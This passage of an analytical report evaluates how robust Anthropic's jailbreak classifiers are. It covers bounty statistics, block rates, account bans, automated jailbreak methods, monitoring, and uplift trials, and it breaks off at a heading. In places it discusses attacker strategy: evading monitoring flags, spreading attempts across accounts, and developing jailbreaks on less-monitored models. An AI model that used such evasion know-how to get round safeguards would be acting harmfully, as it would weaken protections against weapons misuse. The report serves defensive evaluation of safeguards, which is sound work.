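Neither test used the safeguards released with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had warned might be weaker. Later results suggest the warning was justified. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a bounty programme to test four systems that needed little enough compute to run on real traffic. It classed a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

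| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 33 hours on average for the five |
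| Second generation, as built for the product | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours for that one |

The first-generation system lasted 27 hours on average against people who fully succeeded, about half as long as the guards lasted in the public challenge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions differed and the bounty hunters reported their own hours.

The numbers in the table are too small to confirm the steady improvement they seem to show from top to bottom. If the last system were as weak as the one above it, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 48 per cent. If it were as weak as the first generation, the chance would be about 12 per cent. Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and raised the top payment from $25,000 to $35,000 partway through the series,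 so the later testers had a different task and more reason to finish it.

The total effort on the last system was about 1,736 hours, but the person who found the high-risk jailbreak needed only 30 hours. The 30-hour figure is closer to what a talented attacker faces, though a company will be tempted to quote the total. The total is more useful for estimating how often anyone in a crowd will succeed.

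Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak of the new system. This should be read with caution, because Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found one for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme had. The footnote doesn't name the experts. In the paper's acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside groups for red-teaming various versions: AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

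### How much faster the specialists are

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on questions about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

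Seven hours is still less than a quarter of the time that the fastest winner of Anthropic's challenge needed. AISI doesn't name the two models and used its own questions, so the gap may not be entirely due to skill. But the gap is large enough that "50 hours" means little without a description of the person who spent them. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, which is plausible, but AISI did not measure it.

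Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break. AISI found hardly any relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak because it is more capable.

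### Why a block rate says little about persistence

Companies often report the share of attacks that their guards block. For its Claude Opus 4 safeguards report, Anthropic tested the new guards on past attacks from its bounty programme that had extracted at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The guards blocked 98.3 per cent of these attacks, and 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to biology questions.

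These rates understate the risk from a persistent attacker, who tries more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.983ⁿ, which is about one half after 40 attempts.

| Share of attempts blocked | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Attempts for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 93.1% | 10 | 42 |
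| 98.3% | 40 | 175 |
| 99.7% | 231 | 997 |

Participants in the public challenge averaged about 80 chats an hour. At that pace, 40 attempts take half an hour, and even the 997 in the bottom row take less than two working days.

But the calculation can't be right as it stands. The 93.1 per cent in the top row is the score of Anthropic's earlier system on the same past attacks, and Anthropic says red-teamers spent thousands of hours on that system without finding a universal jailbreak. The mismatch arises partly because a success in the table is a single answer, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most of the questions, and partly because attempts aren't independent.

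Suppose 1.7 per cent of attackers have a method that always works, and the others have methods that never do. The safeguards still block 98.3 per cent of attempts on average, but an attacker gains nothing by trying 40 times instead of once, so 98.3 per cent of attackers never get through.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, and each failure teaches them enough to add another one in a thousand to the next attempt's chance. After about 37 attempts, they have an even chance of having succeeded at least once. A company that measured only the first attempt would report a block rate of 99.9 per cent, but this attacker does slightly better than the one who faced a block rate of 98.3 per cent and learned nothing.

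Block rates are useful for comparing two versions of a guard on the same set of attacks, which is how Anthropic used them. They can't measure how long a determined person would take to get past the guard.

### What account bans add

A company can also make each failure take more of the attacker's time. Suppose it bans an account after five blocked attempts. At a 98.3 per cent block rate, with independent attempts, an account has about an 8 per cent chance of getting one answer before the ban. The attacker still needs about 40 attempts for an even chance, but must spread them over eight accounts. If it takes three hours to set up an account that passes the identity checks, the attack takes about 24 hours instead of half an hour.

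Bans do little against an attacker who needs few attempts or has a ready supply of stolen accounts. They also don't erase what an attacker learned before the ban. They matter most against an attacker who needs many attempts, such as a learner. In the public challenge, participants averaged nearly 900 chats each. Anthropic says that in real use it could look for and investigate people who repeatedly trigger the safeguards.

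In this respect, the tests understate the effort a real attacker would need, because red-teamers can fail as often as they like without being banned. Clymer and colleagues proposed adding hours to a tester's score for each ban. Neither of Anthropic's two large tests made such an adjustment, so their results don't show how much longer than 50 hours the winners would have taken if they had kept losing their accounts.

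### Automated attackers

Automation makes the number of attempts matter even more. AISI has announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The method works even if the attacker can see only whether the safeguards blocked an input. AISI says the method also defeated the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from a human-written attack.

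The attacker's main difficulty is avoiding notice. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that the finished attacks are hard to stop in any single conversation, but that developing one sets off a relatively large number of flags. If that meant 100,000 flagged attempts (an invented figure), an attacker limited to five per account would need 20,000 accounts. A company would miss this pattern if it checked each conversation separately, but would have a good chance of noticing it if it monitored accounts and groups of accounts.

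This protection applies only while someone is developing the jailbreak. A person who copies the finished jailbreak triggers few or no flags, and the ban falls on whoever developed it. An attacker might also develop the jailbreak on another company's model, where monitoring is weaker, though it might not transfer.

Anthropic's own automated system matched or beat the company's best bounty hunters in one or two days, which confirms that computing power can now replace much of a jailbreaker's skill. Both tools came from specialist teams, and AISI released its information through a disclosure process meant to give developers time to respond. But software spreads more easily than expertise, so a standard written for attackers who work by hand will probably go out of date quickly.

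### Putting a price on effort

Bounties put a rough price on a jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, depending on their quality and how many questions they got the model to answer. Anthropic calculated that a skilled red-teamer who earned the maximum in 50 hours would make $520 an hour.

That rate applies only to people who know they will succeed. An expert who thinks they have a one in ten chance can expect $52 an hour. In the invited test, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, and the $55,000 in prizes for the public challenge comes to about $15 an hour. Many good security specialists can earn more elsewhere, so those who took part were probably there partly for the interest or the reputation. An unclaimed large bounty is therefore weaker evidence that nobody could have earned it.

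A bounty can also raise the price of a jailbreak on the black market. If somebody can sell a jailbreak to Anthropic for $26,000, a buyer who wants it kept secret should have to offer at least that much. An attacker might still pay less, though. A seller could take $3,000 each from ten buyers and might then claim the bounty as well, and someone who sympathises with the attacker might charge nothing.

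*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the weakest model cost less than about $140 to break.

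The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost, so it doesn't show that the two stronger models are safe from richer attackers. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with just under $30,000, more than twice as much. FAR.AI's result leaves open whether that novice could buy a jailbreak, but it does show that they would have little reason to try if one of the weaker models could give them the same help.

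### The effort each reading implies

The four readings of "robust to persistent attempts" imply quite different attackers.

| Reading | Skill | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-bypass, from the 2023 policy | World-class experts in the threat, with prompt engineers | At least many dozens of hours per subject | None stated |
| Obstacles | A novice in weapons work, who may find or buy a jailbreak | Weeks or months for the whole project, with no minimum for defeating the safeguards | None stated |
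| Quantified, as Clymer and colleagues apply it | A novice, with skilled red-teamers as a cautious substitute | More than two weeks, with estimates of how many people persist for longer | Less than $30,000 |
| Baseline | No attacker named | However long the first Constitutional Classifiers lasted | None stated |

The first-generation guards on Claude Sonnet 3.7 would fail the no-bypass test, since four people broke them in an average of 27 hours. The second-generation system might pass if the testers were bounty hunters, but it might fail against specialists like AISI's, and the 2023 text specifies world-class testers.

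Under the obstacles reading, 33 hours of skilled work is good evidence that a safeguard is robust against a novice who works alone. It is weaker evidence for a novice who buys a jailbreak method, because the seller has already done the work. Anthropic answered in 2025 that secret jailbreaks would be rare, but red-teaming hours can't establish that.

The quantified reading makes the best use of the measurements because applying it means working out how many people would persist for 30 hours, or 300, or pay $14,000. Nobody has measured that. Under the baseline reading, the required effort could be 27 hours or 50, depending on which early guards count as the baseline and who attacks them.

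The Deployment Standard should assume an attacker who knows little about weapons but has a competent jailbreaker's methods, automated tools, several months and perhaps $30,000. Each of these resources is realistic for somebody with funding and a year to spend, and the policy's definition of the threshold describes such a person. Such people may be rare, and a company could fairly say so when estimating the total risk. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so a safeguard that takes 50 hours to defeat adds about 5 per cent to the project. That will deter people who aren't serious, but to stop the rest, the company has to detect the jailbreak while they are still using it.

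## Whether one universal jailbreak is enough to fail

A company may prevent harm by catching an attacker halfway through a six-month project, even though the attacker has already broken its safeguards. Whether the company meets the standard depends on what one working universal jailbreak proves.

On one view, a single universal jailbreak proves that safeguards are not robust, even if they block most attempts, because it gives an attacker the consistent access that the red-teaming criterion is meant to prevent. Anthropic found that its first classifier guards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but participants in its bounty programme still discovered a universal one.

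This strict answer also fits how some researchers used the words at the time. A month after the phrase entered Anthropic's policy, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Anthropic, asked in *Rapid Response* how anyone could safely deploy highly capable models that were not "robust to persistent jailbreaking attempts". They proposed patching jailbreaks quickly as an alternative to robustness.

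The other answer is that only scaled misuse counts, meaning harmful help given to many users, or to one user over a long period. Its supporters rely on the word "consistently" and on the remediation criterion, which allows for some jailbreaks. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for severe jailbreaks in deployed models, including restricting access in emergencies that it could not otherwise mitigate. If one jailbreak were enough to fail the standard, Anthropic would have had to restrict access every time.

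The second answer is the better reading of the policy because it makes every criterion matter. But it is less lenient than it sounds. One attacker who uses a secret jailbreak for three months is committing scaled misuse, so a company that gives this answer has to show that it would notice that attacker.

### Who would notice

A tester who finds a universal jailbreak may report it, but others who find one may publish it, sell it privately or keep it for themselves. Anthropic's main ways to find out are its bounty programme, the threat intelligence firms it hires, and offline monitoring of past traffic.

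| What happens to the jailbreak | Bounty | Threat intelligence | Offline monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester reports it | Anthropic learns of it directly | Adds nothing | Gives Anthropic a chance to check whether monitoring would have caught the tester |
| Someone publishes it | Other people may report it for the reward | Likely to find it, since anyone can | May catch people who use it |
| Someone sells it privately | Helps only if the seller or a buyer also claims the reward | May find the sale, if the firms watch that market | May catch buyers who use it |
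| One attacker keeps it | Helps only if someone else finds the same flaw | Has no post or sale to find | The only direct way to catch the attacker |

Bounties and threat intelligence reveal a jailbreak only if someone talks about it. Offline monitoring doesn't depend on that, but a request that the real-time classifiers don't recognise may also get past a more powerful classifier offline. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's standard detection methods. Anthropic found out because the testers told it, and the fix went well beyond patching that one exploit. If an attacker had found the same jailbreak first, Anthropic might not have noticed.

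Peng and colleagues think monitoring will help most if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of attackers. Anthropic counted the narrow scope of its guards as an advantage, but it also makes flaws harder to detect this way, because fewer well-meaning people will come across a flaw before an attacker does.

A reported jailbreak can still be dangerous until it is fixed. Anthropic decides how quickly to respond based partly on whether the jailbreak is widely known. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but Anthropic may respond more slowly to a confidential report than to a public post, and somebody else could find the same flaw in the meantime.

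### Closing a jailbreak once it is known

There is fairly good evidence that developers can fix a jailbreak they know about. Peng and colleagues collected six types of attack that worked on models with an input classifier. They gave each of five defences a few successful examples, then measured how often new attacks still got through.

The best defence retrained the classifier on machine-written variations of each example attack. After one example of each type, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same type, and by more than 15 for modified versions. Much of the improvement came from the variations. Retraining without them left an average success rate of about 12 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model attempted 1,000 variations for each type.

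In the experiment, the developer starts with an example of a successful attack, but an attacker with a secret jailbreak tries to keep the developer from getting one. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a company responds may be able to design attacks that evade its method.

Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from its two-month exercise with invited red-teamers. It divided the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Dividing by date is a harder test than dividing at random, because testers' methods change over time. But the later testers had been attacking the old guards, so they had no chance to adapt to the new classifier the way a persistent attacker would.

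Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it could take days. If deployment takes three days, training accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total time, so faster training would hardly shorten the exposure window. That total excludes the time before Anthropic learns of the jailbreak, which could be much longer than the rest.

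Anthropic expects that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a new defence against a fundamental weakness would take weeks or months.

Each fix can also make the product worse for honest users. One fix raised the share of questions that the guards wrongly blocked, in a set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thinks it could probably solve this by training on more examples of harmless biology. If it couldn't, and every fix raised the share by the same amount, five fixes would double the original figure to about 36 per cent. More biologists would then need exemptions, and each exemption is another account that an attacker could steal.

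### One day in five to ten

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated how often a member of the public could find a working jailbreak with an internet search. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less".

The report does not derive this figure, but such a share is roughly how long each jailbreak lasts divided by the time between new ones. One day in ten therefore allows for a new public jailbreak every ten days if Anthropic fixes each one in a day, but only every hundred days if each fix takes ten days.

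How well this protects the public depends on how many days of access an attacker needs. Suppose a project lasts 60 days, and each day has an independent one in ten chance that a jailbreak is available. The chance of at least one such day is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or about 99.8 per cent. But the attacker will get only six such days on average, so an attacker who needs 20 will almost never get them.

| Days of access needed, out of 60 | Chance if available one day in ten | Chance if available one day in five |
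|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 7% | 79% |
| 20 | Under 0.0001% | 1% |

If the estimate is right, the safeguards therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who needs one successful day, but a great deal against one who needs 20. For an attacker who needs 10, the level of protection depends heavily on which end of Anthropic's range is correct. Anthropic was relying on its view that a novice needs help over weeks or months.

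But the days are not independent, because a jailbreak that works on Monday will usually still work on Tuesday. Suppose instead that a public jailbreak appears every 200 days and lasts for 20. It is still available one day in ten on average. If the attacker starts a 60-day project on a random day, the chance of getting at least one day of access falls from 99.8 to about 40 per cent. The chance of getting at least 20 days rises from less than one in a million to about 21 per cent. If the 20-day windows come every 100 days, which is the upper end of Anthropic's range, the two chances rise to 79 and 41 per cent.

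An attacker can also choose when to start. The definition of the CBRN-3 threshold allows for up to a year, and anyone who watched the forums for that long would be certain to see a full 20-day window in either case. To guard against long projects, the company therefore needs to limit how long any one window can last, as well as keep the average low. Anthropic allows weeks or months for fundamental flaws, which suggests that some windows will be long.

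Anthropic's estimate covers only public jailbreaks. Someone with a private one can use it every day until the company notices. Suppose offline monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of catching the attacker each day, after that day's answers have gone out. An attacker who needs 20 days has to get through 19 checks undetected, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent, the chance of finishing is about 83 per cent. An attacker who needs only one day always succeeds, because the first check happens after the answers have gone out.

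### The record since May 2025

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would also count failures of its own systems. If its output classifiers stopped working and the model answered harmful questions as a result, Anthropic would treat this as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare.

The lapse in classifier coverage of Anthropic's contractors' conversations came close to this description. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and for them the classifiers were off every day rather than one day in ten.

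The public could not use those platforms, so the lapse does not contradict the estimate, which was about jailbreaks anybody can find. But it is evidence against the assumption behind the estimate, that Anthropic would notice a hole in its defences and close it within days, because this one stayed open for most of a year even though no attacker was hiding it.

Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its second Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the disclosure led the company to revise its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating is no higher than "low".

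The evidence about jailbreaks themselves is better for Anthropic. The best-documented universal jailbreaks of its guards came from testers who reported them, and bounty hunters found none in the second-generation system. These results make it plausible that public universal jailbreaks have been rare. But they measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak rather than how many days one was available, and they can't include jailbreaks that attackers sold or kept to themselves.

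Counting the days also requires deciding which claimed jailbreaks are genuine. In June 2026, an AI researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it was not a true jailbreak, which would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said the researcher had only got past the model's conversational refusals, which are separate from the classifiers. This definition is reasonable and close to what Anthropic meant by "highly effective" in 2025, but it lets the company that made the estimate decide which public claims count against it.

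### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

There was also a much larger dispute over a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. On 12 June, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

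Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, but that the company understood it to be about a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, then, misuse safeguards were the reason for the suspension. But these were safeguards against cyberattacks, not CBRN weapons, and Anthropic had already replaced the Deployment Standard in February.

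The jailbreak was also far from universal. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak.

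Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the reasoning. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*). The company had an interest in saying so, but the prediction is plausible because AISI has broken every system it has tested.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Like the biology guards, the new classifier also affects honest users, because it flags more harmless programming requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive.

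The suspension shows a practical weakness in the strict answer. If a report from friendly researchers can take a model off the market for nearly three weeks, companies have less reason to pay people to look for jailbreaks, and researchers may hesitate before reporting them. A strict test before release avoids some of this problem if independent testers run it, because the company can't choose not to look. After release, failing a system for any reported jailbreak would discourage the reports needed to fix its safeguards.

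Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort they need to turn it into an attack
- how easily they can get hold of it

The four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Universality is only one of these scores, whereas under the strict answer it decides whether the safeguards fail. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets zero for ease of access, while a published one gets the maximum score.

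The scale works less well for a jailbreak that one attacker keeps private. If the jailbreak took months of specialist work to find, it also gets zero for ease of access, even though the attacker already has it. Anthropic can raise the final level above the calculated one when it thinks the formula understates the risk. This would be a good reason to do so, but Anthropic would first have to know that the attacker had the jailbreak.

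### Attackers who were caught

Cyber misuse was never part of the Deployment Standard. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing, with no threshold or required safeguards. But cyberattacks have given Anthropic experience with persistent real attackers, whom red-teaming can't fully imitate.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had got past Claude's refusals, used the model for much of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out how large the campaign was and banned accounts as it identified them.

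The attackers had no reason to claim a bounty or post their method on a forum, so Anthropic had to catch them by watching how they used the model. This shows that monitoring can catch a capable attacker who keeps a method private, though it may do so after some of the harm is done.

A novice who wants a biological weapon would probably be harder to spot than an automated campaign against 30 organisations, which produces a great deal of traffic. The novice's dozens of questions would be a tiny part of total traffic, and many of them might look like a student's.

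Later cases suggest that monitoring still catches misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and found nothing malicious on Fable or Mythos. The result for Fable is mildly encouraging about its stronger safeguards, but the model had been on sale for only about two of those nine months, and attackers may have preferred models that were easier to misuse. The report also covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many went undetected.

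Testers could measure how well monitoring identifies people who bypass the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic said it would run its monitoring classifiers on the systems in its bounty programme for this purpose. Somebody who makes hundreds of attempts in an afternoon is much easier to catch than the novice in the threat model, so a fair test would need some testers to behave like that novice. They would take a jailbreak that already works, ask a few questions a day for several weeks and try not to attract attention.

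The result would be a daily detection rate, which the company could compare with a target. To leave an attacker who needs 20 days with less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing, monitoring would have to catch at least 22 per cent of such attackers each day. A company could publish its rate without revealing anything about the jailbreak. A system should fail if a public universal jailbreak keeps working past a stated time limit, or if the detection rate is so low that an attacker with a private one would probably finish. It should not fail solely because a tester reports a universal jailbreak that the company quickly fixes.

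## How much help a jailbreak gives, and compared with what

A novice who gets past the safeguards unnoticed still has to get something useful out of the model. The answers may leave out a step, contain a mistake that a biologist would spot but a beginner would miss, or take too long to get. In the public challenge, Anthropic found that skilled testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader, which a real attacker does not have, to answer the sixth question.

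The red-teaming criterion covers only information that "greatly increases" an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe, so a jailbreak could work on every question without breaching the criterion if the answers were bad enough. But a company that relies on this argument has to show that the answers are bad, and that the answers an attacker could get elsewhere aren't much worse.

### Details missing from the answers

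To grade the answers in the challenge, Anthropic listed details that often recur when a helpful-only model answers the same question, and gave each answer a point for every listed detail it included. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored 4.8 points, about 69 per cent of the helpful-only model's 7.0.

The real loss may be smaller, because testers moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, which averaged 4.4, and might have scored higher if they had continued. Anthropic says this probably explains much of the gap.

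But Anthropic averaged only the jailbroken answers that passed, which makes the loss look smaller than it was. This may explain why the jailbroken mean was higher on one question, at 4.8 against 4.4 for the helpful-only answers, even though Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. The pass mark on that question was 4, so the helpful-only average probably included some answers below the mark, while Anthropic left out any jailbroken answers below it.

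The points also measure how closely an answer resembles the helpful-only model's, rather than how useful it is. An answer with nine details out of ten is worthless if the missing one is essential and the novice can't find it, while five may be enough if the rest are in a textbook. Giving the jailbreak to novices and seeing how they do is more informative.

### Twenty-four novices and one jailbreak

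Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

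The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. The difference between the internet group and the jailbreak group was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had greatly weakened the model, but warned readers not to assume the same of every jailbreak.

The trial is good evidence that the jailbroken model helped less than the helpful-only one, because a difference between groups of eight has to be large to be significant. It is much weaker evidence that the jailbroken model helped no more than the internet. Suppose the jailbreak raised scores by one standard deviation, which would put its typical user above about 84 per cent of the internet group. A standard test on two groups of eight would detect this effect a little less than half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one half as large, Anthropic would have needed about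 64 people in each group.

Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equal, even in a large trial. To show that, a company has to decide beforehand how big a gain it would tolerate, then show that the whole plausible range of results lies below that limit. Anthropic doesn't mention such a limit.

The jailbreak group also got three days, while the others got two, because of early trouble with the models and the tool. The extra day may have raised the group's scores, and the trouble may have lowered them. Awkward software could therefore explain part of why the group scored lower than the helpful-only group. An attacker with months to work would soon get used to the software, but couldn't do much about bad answers.

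### Newer models lose less

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss of ability under a jailbreak its usual name. It takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. They defined the tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

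jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly before a jailbreak and 60 per cent afterwards, the tax is 25 per cent of its original accuracy. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent, even among attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. A successful jailbreak can therefore make a model nearly useless, but it does not necessarily do so.

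Those tests used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on newer Claude models. They used harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

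Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when set to think for as long as possible. Under AISI's automated method, it lost only about 2 per cent.

Small losses in accuracy can still add up over a project. Suppose a novice needs ten correct answers and can't check any of them or try again. If each answer is 7.7 per cent less likely to be correct, the chance of getting all ten right falls to about 45 per cent of what it was (0.923¹⁰ ≈ 0.45).

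| Model and jailbreak | Accuracy lost per answer | Chance of ten correct answers, as a share of the chance without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, average jailbreak | 33.1% | 2% |
| Opus 4.6 at full thinking effort, average jailbreak | 7.7% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6 at full thinking effort, AISI's automated method | 2% | 82% |

In this example, the tax would be a strong defence for the weakest model and a poor one for the strongest. Real attackers can check some answers and ask again, which would make the tax matter less in every row.

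The tax has not disappeared, however. Zhu and colleagues found that it was nearly twice as high on the questions that needed the most reasoning as on those that needed the least (21.8 against 12.0 per cent, averaged over all the models). In a preliminary test in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task as an agent, the average loss was 40 per cent. Models could also get some of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so the loss might be larger if they had to write out a protocol.

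Most of the 28 jailbreaks also rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers. The one that came closest to the automated method evaded them 84 per cent of the time on two of the three guarded models, and reduced the model's ability by 10 to 14 per cent. Some complicated jailbreaks evaded them more than half the time but reduced ability by about a third. The automated method evaded them at least 92 per cent of the time and reduced ability by less than 5 per cent. For now, an attacker without such a tool may still have to choose between a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers and one that leaves the model capable.

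The percentages are also a poor measure of how capable the jailbroken model still is. Jailbroken Opus 4.6, at full thinking effort, scored higher on all five sets of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 is capable enough to need them, a jailbroken model that outscores it probably is too, as far as harmless questions can show.

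In its 2025 report, Anthropic counted the ability a model loses when jailbroken as a further reduction in the risk from public jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues now advise against relying on this loss in safety cases. They say nobody should assume that a jailbroken model gives less help without testing that particular model, jailbreak and task. Their advice is sound, and it means the trial with 24 novices can't support a claim about any later model.

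### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A jailbreak removes a model's restrictions but adds no knowledge, so a jailbroken model can help people at most roughly as much as an unguarded copy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without classifier guards. The others could use the internet with chatbots blocked.

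The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without.

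Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. People with models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

This trial has a milder form of the same problem as Anthropic's. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter. For example, if each attacker's chance of success rose by 40 per cent, the expected number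 of successful attacks would also rise by 40 per cent.

The limit also applies only to these novices and these models. The participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40 per cent of those with access to a model never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. More practised users might have got more help. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial can't show whether a model helps people set up their own laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and newer models are more capable.

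### Weeks of help, or two days

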